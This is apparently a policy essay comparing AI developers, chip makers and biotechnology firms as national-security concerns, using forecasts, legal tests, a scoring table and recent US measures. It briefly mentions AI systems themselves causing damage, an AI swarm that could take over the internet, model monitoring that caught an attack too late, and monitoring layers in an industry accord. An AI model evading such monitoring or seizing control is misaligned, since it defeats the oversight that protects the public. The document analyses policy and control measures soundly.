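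His position gives people reasons both to believe and to doubt him. He can see unreleased models and internal incidents, and a chief executive usually has little reason to call his own industry dangerous. But the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that some critics dismissed earlier warnings as hype, and saying that a product could take over the internet makes it sound very powerful. Most of the sceptics in Sabin's article work for companies that sell protection against hackers and would benefit from public alarm, which makes their doubts more convincing.

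### Is China the greater danger?

*Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (Business Standard, 2026), an essay by a scholar of international relations and technology, argues that an unregulated American AI industry threatens US security more than a surge in China's capabilities would. It gives two main reasons. First, terrorists, hostile states and the AI systems themselves could do enormous damage with more powerful models. Second, American progress speeds up China's through distillation, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. The essay compares this to a speedboat pulling a water-skier, an analogy it takes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

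Hyams (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, so he isn't a neutral judge. He also ranks accelerationism above China as a threat, which doesn't settle how AI developers rank against other companies.

Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. He believes whoever wins at AI wins overall. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that models need to be safe but said China would overtake the United States during a moratorium. Pete Hegseth had earlier told the military that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the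 risks of imperfect alignment", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*.

These officials have a reasonable answer to the water-skier analogy. Much of China's progress is its own work, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down less. Amodei accepts this danger too. He wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies while slowing down, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

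But a moratorium is only one kind of regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI and makes companies vet their models extensively before release. It claims only that a country can regulate AI and still compete, not that these rules helped China catch up.

Trump disagrees with Amodei about whether AI developers are a source of harm, but his own view of AI supports part of the position he rejects. If the winner in AI wins everything, as he argues, the companies developing it must be extremely valuable targets, and China has strong reason to spy on them.

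David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told AI developers that they could slow down without anyone's permission and accused them of wanting to form a cartel. He also said their motives weren't purely altruistic, because they would face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

Sacks is right that a company can stop by itself. But his account of its motives holds only if a very damaging AI-assisted attack is a realistic possibility, so it gives little reason to dismiss the danger. Liability also has limits, because courts award compensation after the damage and a company can't pay more than it has. According to the Los Angeles Times, Joe Benton, who left one of Anthropic's safety teams in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race where, if one company stops, less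 conscientious people take its place.

A person can distrust AI companies and still believe their warnings. Evan Greer, director of the campaign group Fight for the Future, said people should take AI executives seriously about the danger but not let them write the rules, according to TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*.

### What do biosecurity specialists fear most?

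Many biosecurity specialists still think the worst case is a pandemic that somebody starts on purpose. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued this in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have the information to start new pandemics on their own. He warned that someone who released several viruses at once in busy airports could threaten the stability of civilisation.

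Esvelt's argument doesn't require AI. Scientists were already publishing research that could identify dangerous viruses, and the cost of making DNA was falling. Critics reply that someone who knows a virus's genetic sequence is still far from being able to make, grow and spread it.

More recent work brings AI into the estimate. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies predictions, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%. If AI models could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median estimate rose to 1.5%. Over ten years at a constant yearly risk:

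chance without that ability = 1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3%

chance with it = 1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 14%

Most of the specialists thought models would not reach this level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 reached it in April 2025, within months of the survey.

On these estimates, AI would account for four-fifths of the risk that biosecurity specialists worry about, which is a strong argument for concern about AI developers. However, the test consists of questions about laboratory work, and the 2026 trial in which novices did the work themselves found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. The estimated fivefold increase may therefore be too high, at least for people without training.

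The specialists also thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would together lower the yearly risk back to 0.4%. Biotechnology companies fill those orders, so both industries could help prevent such a pandemic.

Amodei's views overlap with those of the biosecurity specialists. He wrote in June 2026 that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks that AI already poses. According to the essay *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, easy access to biological weapons worries Amodei most. He and Esvelt would probably disagree more about which companies to hold responsible for the worst disaster than about what that disaster would be.

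### The case for treating AI as normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer the best-developed case against treating AI as unlike any other technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that inventing a better model can be quick, but building useful products takes longer, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals or power stations, because people are reluctant to hand over control.

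They also doubt that the developer is the right place to stop misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive e-mail can't determine whether it is for a sales campaign or a fraud. An e-mail provider has a better chance of catching the fraud because it can see where the message came from and how many people received it. They therefore prefer to strengthen the defences around possible victims rather than keep powerful models in the hands of a few companies.

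This argument is weakest when applied to hackers. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may take years to improve its security. If organisations do adopt technology slowly, attackers could gain an advantage during that delay. The Hugging Face attack also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies would keep AI systems under control with familiar methods such as monitoring, because OpenAI's monitoring caught the attack too late.

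Still, one careless company doesn't prove that monitoring can't work, and no AI-assisted attack has yet caused a catastrophe. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI developers are an ordinary security concern, like software companies whose products have serious flaws. Biotechnology companies would then remain the greater concern as a source of mass casualties, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this comparison.

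### Forecasting AI against engineered pathogens

The best numerical comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions. They made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

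The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

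The AI specialists and the superforecasters both ranked AI above engineered pathogens as a risk, but the specialists thought an AI catastrophe was almost six times as likely as the superforecasters did. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters also thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, and put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%.

The figures in the specialists' column are hard to compare because AI specialists estimated the risk from AI, while biosecurity specialists estimated the risk from pathogens. People who think a technology is dangerous are more likely to spend their careers studying its dangers, and this effect may be stronger in one field than the other. The superforecasters judged both risks, so their ranking is easier to interpret. But they earned their reputations on questions answered within about a year, and nobody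 has a record of forecasting events eight decades ahead.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for AI. However, the institute found no clear link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

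These forecasts rank technologies, not companies. A government laboratory could lose control of an AI system, and a university could leak an engineered virus, without any company being at fault. The tournament also had no category for chips. There seems to be no published survey in which experts ranked AI developers, chip makers and biotechnology companies as national-security concerns.

### How could the 2024 prediction be tested?

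Most of the newer statements are no easier to check than the one Axios published in 2024. Checking Cilluffo's claim about where Chinese spies are looking would require access to Chinese plans. Amodei gave a period, March to September 2027, but said only that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet, which is as hard to disprove as the "could" in Axios's article. Congressional committees also tend to invite witnesses who see a threat when they hold hearings about threats, so agreement among witnesses is weaker evidence than it looks.

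The 2024 prediction could be rewritten like this:

*Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, US prosecutors will bring more criminal cases over the theft or attempted theft of trade secrets for use abroad from AI developers than from chip makers, and also more than from biotechnology companies.*

The data would come from public federal court records of cases unsealed by 30 June 2030. A case's category would depend on what the thief was after. Secrets about training or running models would count as AI and chip designs as chips, even if both came from Google. A case that involved both, like Linwei Ding's, would count as half a case for each.

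The prediction requires AI developers to become a larger concern than both chip makers and biotechnology companies, which is less likely than either alone. Suppose a forecaster gives AI developers a 35% chance of exceeding chip makers and a 50% chance of exceeding biotechnology companies. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of both is 17.5%. If they are positively correlated, the chance is higher, up to a maximum of 35%.

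About 20% seems reasonable. There are only a few leading AI developers, prosecutors often take years to bring a case, and the chip and biotechnology industries have many more companies to steal from. A forecaster who thinks spies have already infiltrated most AI developers might choose a higher number.

Probabilities also let readers compare forecasters afterwards. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 20% would score 0.04 if the event didn't happen and 0.64 if it did.

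US court cases are a poor substitute for an FBI count of detected and undetected spies, which would settle the question, but the court records already exist. They leave out thefts from TSMC, Samsung and ASML that are handled by courts in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Since most of the leading AI developers outside China are American, this omission gives AI developers a better chance of ranking first. If they still don't, it will be hard to argue that the 2024 prediction has come true.

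## What criteria would justify treating a company as a security concern?

A count of court cases could show by 2030 which industry thieves preferred, but governments have to decide how to treat companies long before then. They already have legal tests for this, but legislators wrote most of the American ones with foreign companies or buyers in mind. Those tests fit domestic AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rather badly.

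### Lists of foreign companies

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published its Entity List in February 1997. Its purpose was to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to BIS's *Entity List*. The grounds for listing later expanded to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy. The department has since added Fujian Jinhua and Zhipu to the list.

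The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* contains the current test. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that an organisation has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. They can add a company to the Entity List even for something outside its control, such as its government repeatedly preventing American inspectors from checking how it uses imported goods.

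The Entity List test suits companies that could be sources of harm, because it concerns what a company might do with American technology. The wording is broad enough to cover SMEE, the Chinese lithography company that David Feith wants listed. But the regulation forbids listing any "U.S. person", so BIS could not list OpenAI, whatever its agents did.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies uses allegiance as its criterion. Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act covers companies operating in the United States that the Chinese military owns or controls, as well as contributors to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. Officials can list a company without finding anything wrong with its products. The list is therefore a fairly crude test of supplier risk, since a company with a military shareholder can still be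 reliable for years.

The BIOSECURE Act uses both the Pentagon's list and its own criteria, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The Senate's version would have covered any company on the Pentagon's list, even one with no connection to biotechnology, according to JD Supra's *US House Passes FY 2026 NDAA that Includes BIOSECURE*. Congress narrowed this provision in the final text.

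The separate criteria apply to a company that supplies biotechnology equipment or services, is controlled by a foreign adversary's government, and poses a risk, for example by working with that government's military, giving it people's genetic data, or collecting such data without consent. Like the Pentagon's criteria, these address supplier risk, but they are better because they require officials to connect the company's allegiance to something it does.

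### Foreign investment and critical infrastructure

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews deals rather than companies. It assesses the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of the American business and the consequences for national security. The president can block a deal only if there is credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and other laws don't provide adequate powers to deal with the threat.

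The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) scrutinizes foreign investors more closely if the business has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, including genetic test results. It therefore mostly protects companies that a hostile government might target, since such a government can buy a company's secrets instead of stealing them. CFIUS can also deal with companies that could cause harm themselves. In 2024 President Biden ordered the sale of a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mine within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. According to Feith, CFIUS had found that the mine's foreign equipment could help someone spy on the base.

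Since 2001, the United States has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The definition requires neither a foreign owner nor a hostile act. It is a good test of supplier risk because it depends on what would happen if the supplier disappeared. A chip factory that supplies half an industry might meet the definition, but a chatbot that customers could replace within a week would not. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure did not include AI among its 16 critical sectors.

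Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the US government has a national-security interest in both protecting AI developers' trade secrets and understanding and monitoring what they are building. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks it can do both at once. CFIUS helps protect the secrets when the risk comes from a foreign buyer. But none of these US tests was designed to identify an American developer whose own models are dangerous.

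### Britain's figures for AI, chips and synthetic biology

Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, investors must notify the government before they acquire large stakes in companies in 17 sensitive areas. The government can "call in" a deal for a detailed review if it reasonably suspects a risk to national security, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2025). To block a deal or impose conditions through a "final order", it must conclude that the risk is more likely than not to be real and that the order is necessary and proportionate.

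Investors submitted 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. The UK government called in 60 deals and issued nine final orders, only one of which blocked a deal. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government Publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026) reports that AI was involved in 7% of the call-ins (about four deals), down from 21% (about 12 deals) the year before. None of the nine final orders involved AI.

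Synthetic biology, which covers the engineering of organisms, was the only one of the 17 areas with no call-ins, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). It had none the year before either.

There is no separate figure for semiconductors because the government still counts them under advanced materials. Five of the nine final orders involved advanced materials, but at least two of those five were about graphene, a very thin and strong form of carbon, according to A&O Shearman's *Business as usual*. The five therefore can't all be counted as chip cases.

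These figures are a poor basis for ranking the three industries because they count deals, and a company that nobody tries to buy never appears in them, however dangerous it is. Google bought DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI developer, in 2014, years before the act existed. A fall of eight call-ins could also be due to a few deals that happened not to take place.

The definition of AI has also been a problem. Many respondents to a government consultation considered it too broad or too technical, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2026). Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the government now plans to exclude businesses that only use standard AI tools and concentrate on those that develop or modify advanced AI. This would exclude companies like the supermarket with a customised chatbot. Semiconductors will get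 their own area, covering chip design, packaging and manufacturing, so future reports should allow a better comparison.

The buyer seems to matter more than the industry. Investors linked to China accounted for about 2% of accepted notifications but 30% of call-ins, according to the law firm Katten. For investors linked to Britain, the shares were 72% and 52%:

China: 30 ÷ 2 = 15

Britain: 52 ÷ 72 ≈ 0.7

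Deals with a Chinese-linked buyer were therefore roughly 20 times as likely to be called in. The ratio is approximate because the 2% is rounded and six of the 60 call-ins involved deals that nobody had notified. The one blocked deal was a joint venture that would have transferred graphene technology to a Chinese company.

The British act mainly protects target companies, by keeping their technology from buyers who might misuse it. Some of its conditions also reduce supplier risk, for example by requiring a buyer to keep certain capabilities in the United Kingdom. Unlike the Pentagon's list, the act applies to buyers of any nationality, and British investors were involved in five of the nine final orders. The British government rejected a faster procedure for investors from friendly countries, while CFIUS is developing one, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act*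 (2026).

### When does a company become worth spying on?

Feith's "counterintelligence threshold" is the point at which a company's technology becomes valuable enough for a foreign intelligence service to go after it. A prototype suddenly works, or the army starts to rely on a start-up's satellites, and a company that few security officials had heard of six months earlier is now worth spying on. Feith doesn't give a formula, but a simple one captures the idea:

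value of the secrets × chance of obtaining them > cost of the operation

Suppose an operation to steal a company's secrets costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of success. It is worthwhile only if the secrets are worth more than $20 million to the intelligence service. If the company improves its security and halves the chance of success, the secrets would have to be worth more than $40 million. Better security can therefore move a company back below the threshold for a security concern, even if the company remains just as important.

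The leading AI developers are surely above the threshold. The $78 million that OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would have exceeded it in this example, even without counting what a government could do with the model. The threshold is more useful for start-ups, whose value outsiders find hard to judge.

Feith says US officials have no systematic way of noticing when a company crosses the threshold, so they too often find out because it wins a defence contract, happens to know the right people, suffers a break-in or discovers an insider. In the last two cases, spies have identified the company before US officials have. He wants the intelligence agencies to lead a formal effort to identify such companies, and he would start by offering the companies help rather than imposing rules.

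He is right about the problem, but he doesn't define the "identifiable thresholds" that would trigger this help. For AI developers, the government could look at how much compute a company has bought and how its models perform in official tests. A biotechnology start-up is harder to spot, because its most valuable possession may be a single research result stored in a freezer. A government list of important start-ups would be very useful to foreign spies, so officials would have to guard it as carefully as the companies' secrets.

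The threshold covers only companies that are targets for theft. A wider test also needs a criterion for dangerous products, because the polio vaccine that Cutter Laboratories sold in 1955 was dangerous whether or not anyone wanted to steal the recipe. It needs another for dependence, because a country can depend on a factory whose methods are public.

### Six criteria

**Severity of the worst plausible harm** is a criterion drawn from the definition of critical infrastructure and from CFIUS's assessment of consequences. People can imagine almost any company causing a disaster, so a scenario should count as plausible only if each step in it has already happened or has worked in a realistic test.

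The Entity List's standard of "specific and articulable facts" suggests a second criterion, **strength of evidence**. By this criterion, the confirmed thefts from chip makers count for more than worries about what BGI might do with genetic data.

The criterion of **speed of use after theft** comes from Andrew Grotto's argument that a thief can use stolen AI much sooner than stolen chip secrets. None of the legal tests covers it directly. Speed matters because it determines how long a government has to respond. If a thief needs three years to build a factory, officials can still withhold the machines it requires.

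**Availability of substitutes** determines how much damage a supplier can do by failing or refusing to deliver. The definition of critical infrastructure includes this criterion indirectly, since losing something easy to replace can hardly be debilitating.

**Foreign control or conflict with the state** is central to the Pentagon's list and the BIOSECURE Act. A company's nationality is only a rough guide to who controls it. Feith argues that nationality can't settle the question, citing Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that makes much of the server equipment for its American AI partners but has long had large operations in China. Conflict with a company's own government needs even more care as a criterion. It should count if the company might withhold something the government can't get elsewhere, but not if the company has merely criticised a minister or refused a contract.

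The sixth criterion, **adequacy of existing oversight**, is part of the CFIUS law, which lets the president act only where other laws are inadequate. If a regulator can already inspect and close a company's factory, calling the company a security concern adds little.

The table below scores the three industries from 1 (little reason for concern) to 3 (a lot). A high score for substitutes means there are few of them, and a high score for oversight means it has large gaps.

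| Criterion | AI developers | Chip makers | Biotechnology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3: agents could attack hospitals or power grids, and a model could help somebody start a pandemic | 2: losing TSMC would damage whole economies for years, but would kill few people directly | 3: an engineered virus could kill millions |
| Evidence | 2: there are well-documented break-ins, but no known deaths | 3: courts have confirmed thefts, and the dependence on a few factories is easy to measure | 2: accidents have killed people, but evidence that companies misuse genetic data is thin |
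| Speed of use | 3: a thief could run stolen weights within days or weeks | 1: most thieves would need a year or more, plus machines | 1: copying a medicine usually takes years, though a genetic sequence is quick to use |
| Substitutes | 1: competing models are available immediately | 3: only ASML sells EUV machines, and a new chip factory takes years to build | 2: customers can move laboratory tests quickly, but approved drugs slowly |
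| Control or conflict | 2: the leading American developers have no foreign master, but Chinese models are gaining users | 1: the most important companies are in the United States or friendly countries | 3: most American biotechnology companies in one survey used a Chinese manufacturer |
| Oversight | 3: no US federal law requires a licence to release a model | 1: export controls and investment reviews already cover the main dangers | 2: regulators approve drugs, but the screening of DNA orders has gaps |
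| **Total** | **14** | **11** | **13** |

The scores are judgements, and some are debatable. Anyone who thinks China is likely to invade Taiwan would give chip makers a 2 for control. Readers who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology might give AI developers a 2 for severity.

### Anthropic, TSMC and WuXi AppTec

Anthropic scores 3 for severity, 2 for evidence and 3 for speed, for the same reasons as its industry. It gets only 1 for substitutes because one of its commercial partners has already switched to a competitor.

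On control, Anthropic also scores 1. It has been in open conflict with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon can buy from other companies, and Judge Lin found no good reason to expect sabotage. Anthropic scores 3 for gaps in oversight, which brings its total to 13. Most of this comes from what somebody could steal from the company or do with its models, which is a reason to protect and supervise the company but not much of a reason to ban its products.

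TSMC scores 11 and matches its industry on every criterion. Its only 3s are for evidence, because a court has confirmed a theft, and for substitutes, because no other manufacturer could take over its orders. TSMC has done nothing wrong, so it makes no sense to treat it as a suspect. A customer's best response is to keep a stock of chips and support a second supplier.

WuXi AppTec scores 2 for severity because the worst plausible harm is a shortage of medicines, which is serious but far less so than a pandemic. It also scores 2 for evidence, because American dependence on the company is well documented but the alleged military link was not substantiated in court. It scores 1 for speed, 2 for substitutes and 3 for control, since Chinese law applies to it whoever owns the shares. It scores 1 for oversight because regulators already inspect factories that make medicines for Americans. The total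 is 11, two points below the biotechnology industry's.

WuXi AppTec scores lower than the biotechnology industry as a whole because the industry's total combines the worst features of different companies. The Chinese contractor that makes a cancer drug is usually not the company that sells DNA that could help someone build a virus. A leading AI developer, however, has both valuable secrets and dangerous products. Comparing individual companies therefore makes AI developers look like a greater concern, relative to biotechnology, than comparing industries does.

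### How much do the weights matter?

With equal weights, AI developers lead biotechnology companies by one point. The next table shows the totals when one criterion counts three times as much as each of the others:

| Criterion with triple weight | AI developers | Chip makers | Biotechnology companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Evidence | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Speed of use | 20 | 13 | 15 |
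| Substitutes | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Control or conflict | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Oversight | 20 | 13 | 17 |

AI developers stay first in four of the six rows. They fall to last when substitutes matter most, and biotechnology companies overtake them when foreign control matters most. An official who buys equipment for the army might care only about substitutes and foreign control, which would put biotechnology companies first with 5 points, chip makers second with 4 and AI developers last with 3. Someone responsible for preventing disasters might count only severity and oversight, which would give AI developers 6 points, biotechnology companies 5 and chip makers 3.

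Small scoring errors could also easily erase a one-point lead. Suppose each score for AI developers and biotechnology companies is equally likely to be correct, one point too high or one point too low, ignoring the limits of the scale. AI developers would then lead only about 57% of the time, biotechnology companies would lead about 30% of the time, and the two would tie otherwise.

Another weakness of adding up the scores is that strong evidence can offset a lack of danger. A company that has provably lost many unimportant secrets could outrank one that might cause a pandemic. It makes more sense to use evidence to decide how far a government may go, and the other five criteria to decide which companies it should look at first. Without the evidence score, the totals are 12 for AI developers, 11 for biotechnology companies and 8 for chip makers, so the order stays the same but chip makers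 fall further behind.

### Is calling something a threat a political act?

A more fundamental objection is that no table can settle who is a threat. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody with authority successfully presents it as one, a process they call securitisation. A leader says that something valuable, such as the nation, faces a threat to its existence, and asks an audience to accept emergency measures. If the audience agrees, the leader can break the rules of normal politics.

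On this view, the important question about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is what the word "risk" allowed officials to do. They used it to turn a disagreement about contract terms into grounds for excluding a company, and it led one court to defer to the government during a war. The six criteria could even make such abuse easier, because an official who has already chosen a company to punish could fill in the table to justify that choice.

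Governments can misuse the national-security label. In 2018 the Trump administration cited national security when it imposed tariffs on steel from Canada, a close ally, although its defence secretary had written that the military needed only about 3% of American steel production. Companies can misuse the label too. An AI developer that persuades the government to treat its secrets as national assets may get free protection from spies and action against cheaper foreign competitors.

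But the theory was designed to explain how an issue gets treated as a threat, not to determine which threats are real. A government can't avoid that question. Even if it never used the word "security", it would still have to decide whether to let a hostile state buy a company that makes dangerous viruses. The political scientist Rita Floyd argues in *The Morality of Security* (2019) that securitisation can be justified if, among other conditions, the threat is real and the response is proportionate. Her approach keeps the warning about abuse without treating every claim of danger as equally political.

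### An evidence rule

A rule like this would make abuse harder:

*A government may restrict a company on security grounds only if it states in writing what harm it fears, which facts make it more likely than not that the risk exists, and why ordinary law can't deal with it. The company must be able to answer, and an independent judge must be able to check the facts.*

The "more likely than not" standard applies to whether the risk exists, so nobody should have to prove that a pandemic has a 51% chance of happening before acting to prevent it. For an AI developer, it would be enough to show in a realistic test that its model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous virus. Similarly, the British act requires the government to establish a risk to national security, rather than an actual injury, before making a final order.

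Weaker measures should require less evidence. Britain needs only a reasonable suspicion to review a deal, and only nine of the 53 reviews completed in the year to March 2026 (17%) led to final orders, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). Another 40 ended without restrictions, and four ended because the parties withdrew. A government that banned every company it reasonably suspected would therefore mostly ban companies that did not warrant a ban.

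Rare dangers make this problem worse. Imagine 1,000 companies, of which ten are dangerous, and a screening process that catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 5% of the others:

correct flags = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false flags = 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50

Although the process seems accurate, only about 15% of the companies it flags would be dangerous. That is enough to justify investigating a flagged company or offering it help against spies, but not enough to justify excluding it.

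The rule would have stopped the Pentagon from listing WuXi AppTec on the basis of one sentence and a misread ownership figure. It would also have made the section 3252 designation of Anthropic harder to justify, because the government changed its account of the danger within a week of going to court. Britain's removal of Huawei from its 5G networks would probably still have been allowed, because the government could cite documented defects and a verifiable change in the company's chip supply.

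Officials who are negotiating with a company shouldn't write its risk assessment, as Emil Michael did with Anthropic's. Restrictions should also expire unless the government renews them with up-to-date evidence, which is especially important for AI developers because their models change every few months. BIS may remove a company from the Entity List if it has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume it, but the regulation doesn't require BIS to do so. The draft BIOSECURE Act went further because companies would learn which steps could get the label removed, according to Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Included in Draft National Defense Authorization Act of 2026*.

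Publishing reasons matters even when the government has behaved well. Britain publishes summaries of its final orders, but Dechert complains that its annual report doesn't explain which security concerns led to particular call-ins. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the fall in AI cases reflects better companies, fewer deals or a change in priorities. According to Goodwin, the government announced in July 2026 that it would move the unit that reviews these deals to its business department. A department that wants investment may be tempted to overlook a real danger. A rule requiring evidence for restrictions would not prevent this, but requiring written reasons for clearing the most sensitive deals would help.

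The rule has two drawbacks. Following it takes time, so a government needs a way to act at once in an emergency, such as a temporary order that lapses after 30 days unless a judge extends it. The rule is also hard to apply to secret intelligence, because showing the evidence to a company may expose the spy who supplied it. British courts sometimes appoint special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person who can't see it. They usually aren't allowed to discuss the evidence with that person, so they can easily miss an innocent explanation that a company's accountant would have spotted.

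## What do governments do once AI developers count as a security concern?

Since June 2026 the US government has mostly offered AI developers help instead of restricting them. President Trump has issued a memorandum on protecting them, the Justice Department has set up a task force, and six companies have signed a safety accord. Most of the duties in these documents fall on officials, and a developer that ignored the documents usually wouldn't be breaking the law. Companies that sell to the armed forces or intelligence agencies have more to lose, because the government can cancel their contracts.

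### Help against spies

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, test models in joint exercises and strengthen data-centre security. They may also offer the kind of technical support that defence contractors already get.

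This is close to what Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, wants the government to provide. The 120 days ended on 3 October, but in December she was still calling for developers to get classified threat assessments, according to The Free Press Journal. The partnerships may not have delivered much by then, although intelligence sharing is rarely public.

The memorandum binds the agencies only as far as Congress funds them. Its last section bars companies from enforcing it in court, so a developer that asks for help and gets none can't sue.

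Trump also ordered officials to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that the military depends on. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A developer such as Anthropic, which the Pentagon has designated a supply-chain risk, could therefore get the NSA's help with its security while losing its military work.

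In a memo of 13 October, Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force at the Justice Department, named after the administration's new term for AI. The department announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate criminal and civil cases, recommend priorities and write guidance for prosecutors. The task force asks prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation and again before they file charges.

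National Law Review expects the notification step to slow investigations, even though the task force doesn't have to approve them. Under the memo, the task force must avoid delays and prosecutors can skip the notification in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body has also absorbed an AI task force that the department created in January 2026, on Trump's orders, to challenge state AI laws in court. The same officials may therefore protect AI developers from spies and sue states that try to regulate those developers.

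The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments launched in February 2023, did similar work earlier, with teams of prosecutors and agents in more than a dozen cities. It brought 14 cases in its first year and about two dozen by late 2024, including the one against Linwei Ding. Many of the others involved smuggling parts to Russia or Iran and had nothing to do with AI. The Trump administration has reportedly disbanded the strike force. This changes little if the same people still investigate the same crimes, but a committee that coordinates cases can't do the agents' work of finding them.

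### What must the developers do?

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a voluntary review has gaps if major developers don't take part or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

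The government doesn't always rely on voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. After that, developers may find it hard to decline an invitation from the White House.

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White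 House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that, for now, the accord has no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish audit results.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

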